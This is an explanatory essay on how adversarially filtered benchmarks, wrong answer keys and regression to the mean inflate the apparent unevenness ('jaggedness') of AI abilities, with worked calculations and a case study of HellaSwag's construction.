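# How filtered benchmarks and lists of AI failures affect the apparent unevenness of AI abilities

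## What jaggedness means and how a test could create it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are often very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, and they judge it against the pattern of abilities found in people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, illustrates it with two results. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal, at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. The best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, read 50.1% correctly, against 90.1% for people. These results are uneven by human standards because a person who can win a gold medal at the Olympiad can almost certainly read an analogue clock.

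Most evidence that AI abilities are uneven comes from tests. Several well-known tests contain questions that their makers kept because AI models got them wrong. Such tests will show models failing, whatever else the models can do. It therefore takes some work to establish how much of the reported unevenness comes from the models and how much from the choice of questions.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models. Each question or task is an item, and the pool is the set of candidate items from which the designers choose. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats a benchmark as a sample from all the possible questions in a domain, ranked by how likely a competent expert is to answer them correctly at the first attempt. Designers do not draw that sample at random. They typically pick items that span a range of difficulty and have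 clear, checkable answers. This is sensible for ranking models, but a score of 60% on the chosen items applies to the rest of the domain only to the extent that those items resemble the rest.

Language models produce their answers partly at random, so a model may solve an item once and miss it the next time. Its pass rate on an item is the probability that it solves the item on one attempt. A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same items, and it can vary greatly with the group and the rules. ARC-AGI-1, for example, is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) reports that workers recruited online solved 64.2% of the harder set of public puzzles within three attempts and 47.8% on the first. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and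 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the competition built around the test.

### The word

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) introduced "jagged" to the discussion in September 2023. It described a "jagged technological frontier" after an experiment with 758 management consultants, in which AI did some tasks easily while others that seemed about as difficult were beyond it. The boundary between these tasks is jagged because a task's apparent difficulty is a poor guide to which side it falls on.

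On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, posted the phrase "Jagged Intelligence" on social media. He meant that the best language models could solve complex mathematics problems and still get wrong whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 paper, replied three minutes later with a link to it, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it before. O'Toole (2026) recounts this exchange in *Phrase*, a note on the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

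Karpathy's version shifted attention from the tasks to the system and compared it with people. He wrote that some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically, in both cases "by human standards", as Metz (2026) reports in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*. Metz also reports that Karpathy contrasted this with the human brain, where knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood.

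By 2026 the word was in general use, though its meaning had drifted somewhat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies it to systems that excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) applies it to much smaller differences, where a model answers one prompt correctly and a nearly identical one wrongly. In November 2026, Mollick used the word again in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post about a new Anthropic model in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He wrote that the jaggedness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and found what remained partly in taste and judgment, which he admitted were harder to describe. The examples that made the word popular soon became outdated. The broad sense, unevenness across tasks compared with the human pattern of abilities, has lasted better, and it is the one that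 benchmarks can address.

### The jaggedness index

We can't use a verbal definition of jaggedness to determine whether one model is more jagged than another. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a numerical measure. Because people's abilities are uneven too, the measure treats a model as jagged only to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. A model that matches the human pattern counts as smooth.

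The calculation starts from a list of tasks, which Morris and colleagues call a capability profile. For each task, take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around their average. The result is a z-score: how many human standard deviations the model stands above or below the average person. Next, clip every z-score at a limit C, for example 3, so that one vastly superhuman result cannot swamp the others:

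z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ))

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these clipped scores across the N tasks in the profile, where z̄′ is their mean:

J = √[ (1/N) · Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

J lies between 0 and C. It is zero whenever the model is better than people by the same amount on every task, or worse by the same amount on every task.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Gemini models and two tasks. The mathematics task is AIME 2025, a 15-question American school contest on which the human average is 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The visual reasoning task is ARC-AGI-1, on which the human average is 64.2%, taken from LeGris and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on AIME, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 1.99. It scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, so its z-score there is (41 − 64.2) / 22.8, or −1.02.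 With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores.

| Model | AIME 2025 | z | ARC-AGI-1 | z | Mean z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks, and it improved more on the one where the older model was weak, so J fell by about 0.60. Morris and colleagues read this as Gemini becoming smoother, but they stress that they chose the two benchmarks only to illustrate the method.

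The example also shows how much J depends on which tasks are in the profile. If Gemini 2.5 Pro were given ten tasks, and its scores matched its AIME score on nine and its ARC-AGI-1 score on the tenth, J would drop from 1.50 to 0.90. That drop is as large as the one between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro in the original example, even though here the model has not changed. If all ten tasks were like AIME, J would be zero. ARC-AGI-1 was also not a neutral choice for the second task, since its designers wanted puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI.

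The human baselines matter nearly as much. The AIME average comes from students who qualified for the contest, and Morris and colleagues describe it as an expert average, whereas the ARC-AGI-1 average comes from online workers. If the AIME baseline were ordinary adults, most of whom would presumably score close to zero, the mathematics z-score would probably reach the limit of 3 and J would be about 2.0. If the ARC-AGI-1 baseline were people's first attempts, which average 47.8% with a standard deviation of 23.2, the model's z-score there would be −0.29 and J would be 1.14.

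The formula also calls for the spread among people, but the 22.8 appears to be the spread among puzzles, because LeGris and colleagues averaged success rates puzzle by puzzle. People probably varied more than puzzles did, since about a third of the participants solved every puzzle they tried and a sixth solved none, although each saw only a handful. Morris and colleagues translate −1.02 as roughly the bottom 16% of human performance, which does not follow if the 22.8 isn't the spread among people.

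Even a perfect system would have a J of 0.47 on this profile, half the difference between its two z-scores. Full marks give a z-score of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, because the average person scores closer to the maximum on ARC-AGI-1. The best models now come close to full marks on that visual task, so the valley in the worked example has gone. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table kept by the non-profit organisation that runs the tests, lists several at 98.5% by November 2026, a z-score of about 1.5.

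J is still useful because it requires anyone who calls a model jagged to name the tasks and the people. But it cannot correct for a biased list of tasks, because it takes the list as given.

### Two explanations

If a model's published results give a high J, one explanation is that the test makers selected items the model fails. Consider a model that solves 900 of 1,000 candidate items in arithmetic and 900 of 1,000 in reading. The designers of the arithmetic test use all 1,000 items. The designers of the reading test want a harder test, so they run the model, discard the 900 items it solved and publish the remaining 100. If the model fails those items again, it scores 90% in arithmetic and zero in reading, although it did equally well on the two full pools. The filter didn't use human performance, so people may find the remaining items no harder than the discarded ones, in which case the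 model's z-scores for the two subjects also differ. The filter has created apparent jaggedness, which means unevenness in the reported scores, whatever its cause.

The other explanation is that training produced uneven ability. Morris and colleagues lean toward this view, describing jaggedness as a structural property of current architectures and scaling methods. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) reports on small networks that became uneven in ability after training on a task whose inner workings the researchers knew exactly.

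Uneven test scores can reflect both real differences in ability and filtering. If a designer keeps the items a model fails, and the model is weaker in one area, more of the remaining items will come from that area. The finished test then makes a real weakness look larger than it is. Showing that a test was filtered therefore doesn't prove that the model's abilities are even. But if the only measurements come from filtered tests, the size of the unevenness remains unknown, despite any proof that training causes it.

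The explanations predict different results when someone draws the test items by a rule that ignores what models can do. Unevenness created by selection should shrink, while unevenness created by training should remain. Selection can also hide unevenness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. A set of tests that omits the awkward tasks will make a jagged system look smooth. Morris and colleagues also allow for this, and suggest comparing the jaggedness that benchmarks measure with the jaggedness that users notice.

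### Low scores, uneven scores and real weaknesses

Arguments about jaggedness tend to run together three claims: that a score is low, that scores are uneven, and that a weakness exists.

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions. That score alone doesn't show that the model's abilities are uneven, because a model that trailed people by the same margin on everything would have a J of zero.

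A claim of unevenness requires scores on at least two tasks and a common scale, but none of the scores has to be low. In the worked example, Gemini 3 Pro beat the human average on both tasks and still had a J of 0.91. Selection undermines this kind of claim the most, because the difference between a score on a filtered test and a score on an unfiltered one reflects how the items were chosen as well as the two abilities.

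One failure that recurs under fair conditions is enough to show that a weakness exists, no matter how someone found it. If a model reliably ranks 9.11 as larger than 9.9, it has that weakness, even if someone tried a thousand other questions first. Those other questions matter only for judging how common such failures are.

Fair test conditions are hard to achieve. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) criticises most AI studies for reporting accuracy on a benchmark and assuming that it stands for the underlying ability. A year later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two results for the same model. It scored 62.7% with a standard set-up, in which it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. The higher score came with a lower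 effort setting, so extra effort is unlikely to explain the difference. Someone who had seen only the 62.7% would have attributed to the model a weakness that lay mostly in the set-up.

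## The arithmetic of keeping only what a model fails

In the earlier reading example, the designers threw out the 900 items that a model had solved, and the model then failed the remaining 100 a second time. Real models are rarely that consistent, and some of the 100 will be items that the model usually solves but happened to miss. The score falls less when the test contains more of these items.

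In adversarial filtering, researchers build a test by keeping only the items that a model fails. This model is the filter model, and the items they keep are the surviving items.

### Luck and lasting weakness

Suppose the filter model has a pass rate p on each item in the pool, and p varies from item to item. A Beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 with parameters a and b, can describe this variation. Its height at p is proportional to p^(a−1) · (1−p)^(b−1), and its average is a/(a+b). When a and b are both large, the pass rates cluster around the average. When both are below 1, the pass rates concentrate near 0 and 1, so the model almost always solves some items and almost never solves others.

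The designers run the model k times on each item and keep the item only if every attempt fails. If the attempts are independent, an item with pass rate p survives with probability (1−p)^k. Multiplying the original curve by that probability gives the curve for the surviving items:

p^(a−1) · (1−p)^(b−1) · (1−p)^k = p^(a−1) · (1−p)^(b+k−1)

This is another Beta distribution, with b+k in place of b. The model's expected score when it takes the filtered test is therefore

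a / (a + b + k)

Here are two pools on which the model averages 80%.

| Pool | Failures required | Share of pool kept | Expected score on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(8, 2) | none | 100% | 80% |
| Beta(8, 2) | one | 20% | 73% |
| Beta(8, 2) | five | 0.3% | 53% |
| Beta(0.8, 0.2) | none | 100% | 80% |
| Beta(0.8, 0.2) | one | 20% | 40% |
| Beta(0.8, 0.2) | five | 5.9% | 13% |

After one run the pools look identical, because the model solves 80% of each and the filter keeps the other 20%. Rerunning the model on the kept items shows the difference. In the Beta(8, 2) pool, the model has a pass rate below 50% on only about 2% of the items, so nearly every failure is bad luck, and the score climbs most of the way back to 80%. In the Beta(0.8, 0.2) pool, the pass rate is above 90% on about three items in five, and most of the failures come from the rest. Many of those failures reflect lasting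 weaknesses and recur on the rerun, but the model still solves 40% of the kept items.

Statisticians call this recovery regression to the mean. Cases chosen for an extreme result tend to be less extreme when measured again, and the effect is stronger when the first measurement is a poorer predictor of the second. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) gives the standard formula, z(X) = r · z(Y), where z(Y) is the first score and z(X) is the predicted second score, both in standard deviations from the average, and r is the correlation between the two. For items that a model either passes or fails, this means that a model averaging m on the pool has an expected score of m(1−r) on the items it failed once. In the first pool r is 1/11, which gives 73%, and in the second it is 1/2, which gives 40%. This result holds for any distribution of pass rates, not only a Beta distribution. A designer who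 runs the model twice on the whole pool can estimate r and predict the effect of one round of filtering.

Shanks was writing about psychology, where the same mistake has a long history. To show that people learn something unconsciously, researchers pick out the participants who scored zero on a test of awareness and check whether they still perform well. Shanks simulated 200 participants whose awareness and performance scores correlated at 0.28. All participants together averaged 101 on performance, and those with awareness scores of zero or less averaged 64. Noise in the awareness scores is enough to produce this appearance of unconscious learning, because some of the "unaware" participants were aware but scored low by chance.

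Noise of this kind has distorted at least one well-known AI benchmark. ImageNet-v2, a replication of the large labelled photograph collection ImageNet, was meant to match the original in difficulty. Its makers matched the photographs on the fraction of human annotators who agreed with each label. They measured average agreement of 73% for the new photographs and 71% for the old. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed each photograph to 40 new annotators and found 80.7% agreement for the new photographs and 85.2% for the old. Some of the new photographs had been selected because chance had inflated their first measurement. Models had scored 11.7 points lower on the replication, and only 3.6 of those points remained unexplained after Engstrom and colleagues corrected for the bias. They compare the problem to flipping many fair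 coins ten times each, where a few will land heads every time and those flips cannot distinguish them from rigged coins.

Luck accounts for far more of a language model's failures on some tasks than on others. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) tested a small model, R1-1.5B, on arithmetic problems in base 7. The model solved 8% of three-digit additions on the first attempt, but 98% at least once in 32 attempts. It solved no multiplications with seven digits or more, even with 32 attempts at each. A filter that ran the model once on each problem and kept the ones it failed would keep nearly all of both sets.

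Large pools of test questions probably look more like Beta(0.8, 0.2) than Beta(8, 2). *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026) tested six models on about 2,500 questions about bazi, a Chinese system of fortune-telling. All six answered 45% of the questions correctly, and all six failed 8%. If every question were equally hard and the models' errors were independent, a pool in which all six models got 45% right would have fewer than one question in 100,000 that all six failed. The questions must therefore differ greatly in difficulty, or some must have faulty reference answers.

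The Beta distribution is a reasonable approximation. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) fitted it to several models' failure rates on hard coding and mathematics tasks, and the fitted curves tracked how often the models succeeded at least once as the number of attempts grew. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that, under this distribution, the share of items that survive k attempts shrinks in proportion to k^(−a) when k is large. Doubling the number of attempts then removes about 43% of the remaining items if a = 0.8, and more than 99% if a = 8. If many items remain after many attempts, something other than bad luck therefore explains the failures, though the cause may be wrong answer keys.

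### The filter model and everyone else

Filtering also affects models differently. Suppose two models, A and B, attempt 100 items, and their results do not vary from run to run. Both solve 70 items, A alone solves 10, B alone solves 10, and neither solves the last 10, so each model scores 80%.

| Test | Items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 100 | 80% | 80% |
| Items A fails | 20 | 0% | 50% |
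| Items B fails | 20 | 50% | 0% |
| Items both fail | 10 | 0% | 0% |

B appears far better than A on the items that A fails, and using B as the filter model reverses the result. The 50% measures how much the two models' failures overlap, so neither table row shows which model is better. If their failures were unrelated, B would solve 80% of the items that A fails, as it does in the full pool. If they failed exactly the same items, B would also score zero.

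Related models have the most failures in common. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered test sets with one model and then ranked others on what was left. When the filter model and the tested model were built from the same pretrained model, the tested model's rank never improved and sometimes fell. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at four-option questions that two models both got wrong. If the models chose randomly among the three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time, but two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Accurate models also agreed more than weak ones, even when different companies had built them. This suggests that a test filtered by one leading model will also be hard for its rivals, though it doesn't show exactly how often both models fail.

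Designers can reduce the unfairness by keeping only the items that every model in a large set fails. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long software workflows, 19 models all failed the same 18 of 226 groups of tasks. Those groups lowered every model's score without changing the ranking. The unfairness returns when someone adds a model from outside the original set, because the items that model passes have not been removed.

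### From one test to an uneven profile

Filtering can make a profile look more jagged, but it flattens the profile if designers filter every subject with the same model and the same rule.

Suppose a model averages 90% in mathematics, where its pass rates on individual items follow Beta(0.9, 0.1), and 60% in history, where they follow Beta(0.6, 0.4). The difference is 30 points. On items it has failed once, its expected scores on another attempt are 45% and 30%. On items it has failed five times in a row, they are 15% and 10%, a difference of only 5 points. The weakness in history still shows in the number of items kept. If each subject began with 1,000 items, one round of filtering leaves 100 in mathematics and 400 in history. A designer who then picks 100 from each to balance the test removes that difference in counts.

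Skills within a subject can disappear from a benchmark in the same way. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that adversarial filtering can remove all coverage of skills that a task requires but the filter model already has. A reading test might lose every item on pronouns, for example, and the model would get no credit for understanding them.

The effect on jaggedness is the opposite when a filtered subject is compared with an unfiltered one. Suppose a model starts with identical pass rates in two subjects, and only the second is filtered. If people average 60% in both, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the filter does not change how people score, the jaggedness index J is half the distance between the model's two z-scores.

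| Pool in both subjects | Failures required | Unfiltered subject | Filtered subject | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(8, 2) | one | 80% | 73% | 0.18 |
| Beta(8, 2) | five | 80% | 53% | 0.67 |
| Beta(0.8, 0.2) | one | 80% | 40% | 1.00 |
| Beta(0.8, 0.2) | five | 80% | 13% | 1.67 |

J should be zero in every row, since the model is equally good at both subjects, but in the last row it is higher than the 1.50 that Morris and colleagues calculated for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Published profiles of AI models often mix tests in this way, because companies and surveys use whatever benchmarks are current, and the designers of those benchmarks followed different rules.

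J depends on the assumption about people. If the items the model fails are also harder for people, the human average falls along with the model's score and the gap narrows. With a human average of 40% on the surviving items, J in the third row drops from 1.00 to 0.50. If the designers also keep only items that people find easy, the human average and J both rise.

### Wrong keys

The official answer to some items is wrong. A model that answers such an item correctly gets no credit, so the filter keeps the item.

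Suppose that 30 of 1,000 items have wrong keys, or 3%, and that the model solves 90% of the other 970. It fails 97 valid items and, as long as it never happens to give the mistaken answer, all 30 of the faulty ones. The test then contains 127 items, and 24% of them have wrong keys. Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a failure given a wrong key into the probability of a wrong key given a failure, gives the same answer:

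P(wrong key | failure) = (1 × 0.03) / (1 × 0.03 + 0.10 × 0.97) ≈ 0.24

A stronger filter model leaves fewer items, and a larger share of them have wrong keys. If the model solves half the valid items, about 6% of the surviving items have wrong keys. If it solves 99%, the share is 76%.

Repeating the filter increases the share of items with wrong answer keys, because a model eventually passes valid items by luck, which removes them, but fails wrongly keyed items every time. If the pass rates on valid items follow a Beta(0.9, 0.1) distribution, requiring five failures instead of one raises the share of wrong keys from 24% to 56%. If they follow Beta(9, 1), where failures are mostly accidents, the share rises to 98%. Rerunning the model can't distinguish a wrong key from a lasting weakness, since the model fails repeatedly in both cases. With 24% wrong keys, a perfect model would score 76%,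 and readers might mistake the missing 24 points for a lasting gap in its abilities.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which two teams have relabelled by hand. Guo calculates the share of wrong labels among the images that survive a filter as θ = πc/f, where π is the share of wrong labels in the pool, c is the share of wrongly labelled images that survive, and f is the share of all images that survive. Wrong labels made up 11.1% of the pool, 28% of the images that one standard classifier failed, and 61% of the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers failed.

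The classifiers failed consistently on the surviving images. When shown eight new random crops of each, they gave the official label only 0.7% of the time. But only 11% of the images were hard in the way a designer would want, showing a single, correctly labelled object that no classifier recognised. Others had wrong labels, and many showed several objects, at least one of which a classifier had correctly named.

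The share of wrong keys still rose less than the simple calculation predicts, because the calculation assumes that every wrong key survives (c = 1). Guo's figures imply that c was only about 0.6 for the single classifier and 0.2 for all 66 together. The classifiers often gave the same wrong label as the key, perhaps because they had learned from training images with similar mistakes. If c were 0.6 in the 1,000-item example, the share of wrong keys would be about 16%.

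Human checking after filtering can remove many of the faulty items that the filter keeps. For ImageNet-A, annotators selected clear images of single objects from photographs that a classifier had misclassified. One annotator who relabelled a sample for Guo found 10% of its labels wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. AdVQA, a set of questions about images that had fooled models, had fewer disputed answers than an ordinary set of the same kind (10.5% against 19.2%), and its builders had also removed invalid questions. *SABRE* (2026), a recent method for building such tests automatically, requires a person to verify every item that the filter keeps, because a failure may come from a wrong reference answer.

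The risk of keeping a large share of faulty questions is greatest when models already answer almost every question in a pool correctly, which is also when designers are most tempted to filter. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) examined older benchmarks on which leading models score close to 100%. On several of them, including the school mathematics test GSM8K, the share of mislabelled or badly written questions was larger than the error rate that companies reported for their best models. If a designer kept only the GSM8K questions that one of those models failed, much of the remainder would probably be faulty.

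### Why scores start near zero and then climb quickly

Models score low on a filtered test when it is released, and later models often improve on those scores quickly. Both patterns follow from how pass rates depend on ability.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, puts the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the item on one scale. In the simplest version, which Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, use to analyse AI benchmarks, the pass rate is

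P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

where θ is now the model's ability and d is the item's difficulty. The curve is S-shaped. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a pass rate of 50%. Three units below, it has a pass rate of 5%, and three units above, 95%. Most of the change happens in the middle.

Suppose a pool has equal numbers of items at difficulties −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6, and the filter model has ability 0. The model averages 50% on the pool. The designers keep an item only if the model fails it on all five attempts. This removes nearly all the items at −6 and −3 and 97% of those at 0, but keeps most of the items at 3 and nearly all of those at 6. Later models have higher abilities.

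| Ability | Score on full pool | Score on filtered test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (filter model) | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 70% | 26% |
| 6 | 89% | 71% |
| 9 | 99% | 97% |

The models improve by the same amount at each step. The second step adds 19 points on the full pool but 45 on the filtered test, because the remaining items are similar in difficulty and the models start solving many of them at once. The filter has also removed the items that every model already solved, which leaves more room for scores to rise. Someone who saw only the filtered test might conclude that the first model almost completely lacked an ability and that a later one suddenly acquired it.

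The same pattern appears when researchers fit curves to whole benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) model a score as an S-curve that is steeper when the tasks are closer together in difficulty. They found that most AI benchmarks saturate, meaning that models reach nearly the highest possible score, within years or even months. They also point out that scores on the flat part of the curve are weak evidence of how hard a benchmark is, and that their own estimates probably exaggerate the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason. A model could score 3% whether the tasks it fails are slightly too hard for it or far too hard.

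Designers now aim for that flat part. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that leading models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark, so that it lasts longer. This is reasonable for tracking progress, but it makes a launch score a poor measure of how weak models are. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) says that its low launch scores are partly by design and attributes the fact that they were above zero to noise in the models' answers.

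A test can be weighted toward hard items even without filtering. Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of every item in 25 popular benchmarks and compared each benchmark with an even spread from its easiest item to its hardest. In ten of them, item difficulties would have to shift by an average of at least a tenth of the full range to make the spread even. If two models tie on easy items and differ on hard ones, the gap between their scores will depend on the benchmark's share of hard items.

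### When attempts depend on each other or the pool changes

The Beta calculation assumes that repeated attempts at an item are independent once its pass rate is fixed. This assumption fails completely when a model runs with its randomness switched off, because five runs give the same answer and the four extra failures add no information. More often, the dependence is partial. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI errors shift systematically with the wording of a question, the settings and the surrounding context, so they are not the random noise that theories of human testing assume. A model that misreads one phrasing may fail an item five times in a row, then solve it once someone rewords it. Under the formula, those failures would count as strong evidence of lasting weakness, and a rerun with the same wording would seem to confirm it.

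Using several filter models does not restore independence, because models tend to fail the same items. If five models each failed 20% of a pool and their failures were unrelated, all five would fail only about three items in 10,000. Real models share far more failures. Guo's 66 classifiers all failed the same 3.8% of ImageNet, whereas unrelated failures would have left no images that all of them failed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar dependence when small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. Different models' errors on the same item correlated at 0.59, so averaging answers from 30 models reduced the error only about as much as averaging 1.65 independent ones. Faulty answer keys explained little of this, since removing the suspected ones changed the models' shared error by about 5%.

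Difficulty curves also assume that, once a model's ability is known, its success on one item does not help predict its success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that this assumption fails when items share some factor beyond ability. A filter can easily collect such items, for example a hundred questions that all require reading a diagram. A model that learns to read diagrams will solve many of them together, and its score will jump by more than the curve predicts.

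All these calculations also assume that the pool of questions was fixed before the filter ran. If people write questions while watching the model's answers, they can keep adjusting a question until the model fails. Suppose the model has a pass rate of 90% on every version of a question. A writer who tries seven versions has a 52% chance of seeing at least one failure, and submits a version that failed. The model will still solve that version 90% of the time on a rerun, so this kind of search fills a test with chance failures. But writers who notice that the model often fails questions about dates will write more of them, which shifts the pool toward real weaknesses. The rerun score can then be well below what the original pool would have predicted.

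## HellaSwag: choosing wrong answers that fool a model

Designers can filter a multiple-choice test without discarding questions, by replacing the wrong answers until a model can no longer pick out the right one. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built two tests of common sense this way, SWAG in 2018 and HellaSwag in 2019. When HellaSwag came out, people scored 95.6% on it and the best model scored 47.3%. It became one of the most widely used tests of common sense in language models.

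Each item describes the start of an everyday scene and offers four ways for it to continue. In an example from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a woman is outdoors with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. In the four endings, she rinses the bucket and blow-dries the dog's head, uses a hose to keep the dog from getting soapy, gets the dog wet before it runs off again, or climbs into the bath with it. The third ending is correct because a person wrote it when describing the video of the scene. A language model wrote the other three.

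### How the filter works

People who write wrong answers tend to leave clues in them, such as a favourite word or a typical length. Researchers call these clues annotation artifacts. In *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) cite a program that only counts words and short phrases, yet scores 67.0% on SNLI, an older test of reasoning about sentences, against a baseline of 34.3%. They devised adversarial filtering to produce wrong answers without such clues.

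1. Take two consecutive captions from a video. The first caption and the opening noun phrase of the second form the context, and the rest of the second is the correct ending.
2. Have a language model write 1,023 other endings for the same context, and assign nine of them as the current wrong endings.
3. Split the contexts at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
4. On the training part, train a discriminator, a model that tries to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
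5. In the test part, find wrong endings that the discriminator rates below the real one. For each context, replace two of them with endings from the pool that it rates higher.
6. Make a new random split, train a new discriminator and repeat until its accuracy stops falling.
7. Show people the real ending and five of the surviving wrong ones, and remove wrong endings that they find too good or that are gibberish.

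The filter model, called the discriminator, changes in every round. Zellers and colleagues call a dataset adversarial for a type of model if a model of that type, trained on all the items but one, tends to get the remaining item wrong. The filtering therefore targets whatever a model of that type can learn from the data, rather than the mistakes of one finished model.

For SWAG, the discriminator combined four simple models that used features such as length, word choice and how predictable an ending was. Zellers and colleagues chose these models to remove wrong endings that could be spotted by style and keep those that made no sense. The discriminator's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. On the finished test, the word-counting program scored 29.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. The best system they tried, ESIM+ELMo, scored 59.2%, and a majority vote of five online workers scored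 88% on a sample of 100 questions.

### Why SWAG was soon too easy

BERT, a language model pretrained on Wikipedia and books, soon scored over 86% on SWAG. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how by retraining and retesting BERT on altered versions of SWAG's questions. When they removed the context, so that BERT saw only the four endings, its accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 74.8%. When they kept the context but shuffled the words in each ending, its accuracy dropped by less than 10 points. With both changes, BERT still scored 60.4%, slightly more than ESIM+ELMo had scored on the unaltered questions.

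BERT could evidently answer most of SWAG without knowing what had happened in the scene. Common sense may explain some of this, since a few endings are absurd in any context, such as the SWAG paper's example of riding a horse using a hose. But it can hardly explain a score of 60% on scrambled endings with no context. The human and machine endings must have differed in word choice.

The filter could not fix this, because it could only choose among endings that the language model had generated. When the researchers reran the filtering with BERT-Large, the larger version of BERT, as the discriminator, its accuracy leveled off at about 75% because the pool held too few endings that it would misclassify as human-written. When they replaced SWAG's generator with OpenAI's original GPT, accuracy fell below 30%.

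HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT-Large to select them. It kept one of SWAG's two sources, the ActivityNet video captions, and added how-to articles from the website WikiHow. On WikiHow, BERT-Large's final accuracy was about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. The researchers chose two sentences, in what they call a "Goldilocks" zone, where machine-written text is nonsense to people but models fail to detect it.

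### Selecting for people as well

On the video captions, the filter reduced BERT-Large's accuracy to chance, but people chose the real ending only 60% of the time because many of the machine-written endings were reasonable.

Zellers and colleagues then ran several rounds of human filtering. Workers saw the real ending among five machine-written ones. After each round, the researchers kept the three wrong endings that workers liked least and added two new ones. They also estimated how likely workers were to prefer the real ending for each context, and kept only the 25,000 contexts from ActivityNet and the 45,000 from WikiHow where this was most likely. The test was therefore selected both for wrong answers that fool a model and for questions on which people agree.

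| Source | Stage | People | BERT-Large | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActivityNet | before human filtering | 60% | 25.5% | 34.5 |
| ActivityNet | finished test | 94.0% | 51.7% | 42.3 |
| WikiHow | before human filtering | 93.5% | 41.1% | 52.4 |
| WikiHow | finished test | 96.5% | 45.0% | 51.5 |

Human filtering raised both scores. It widened the gap by about 8 points on the video captions and left it almost unchanged on WikiHow, so most of the final gap did not come from this step.

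Much of the human filtering was also necessary, because a question has no single right answer if people find a machine's ending as good as the real one. But keeping the contexts with the highest agreement also removes fair questions that people find hard. The human score of 95.6% therefore comes from questions chosen partly because people do well on them, and using it as the human baseline inflates the jaggedness index.

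### The filter model came first

A simple account of adversarial filtering predicts that the filter model will do worst on the finished test. BERT-Large did best.

| Model | HellaSwag test score |
|---|---|
| BERT-Large (filter model) | 47.3% |
| GPT (wrote the wrong endings) | 41.7% |
| BERT-Base | 40.5% |
| ESIM+ELMo | 33.3% |
| Guessing | 25.0% |

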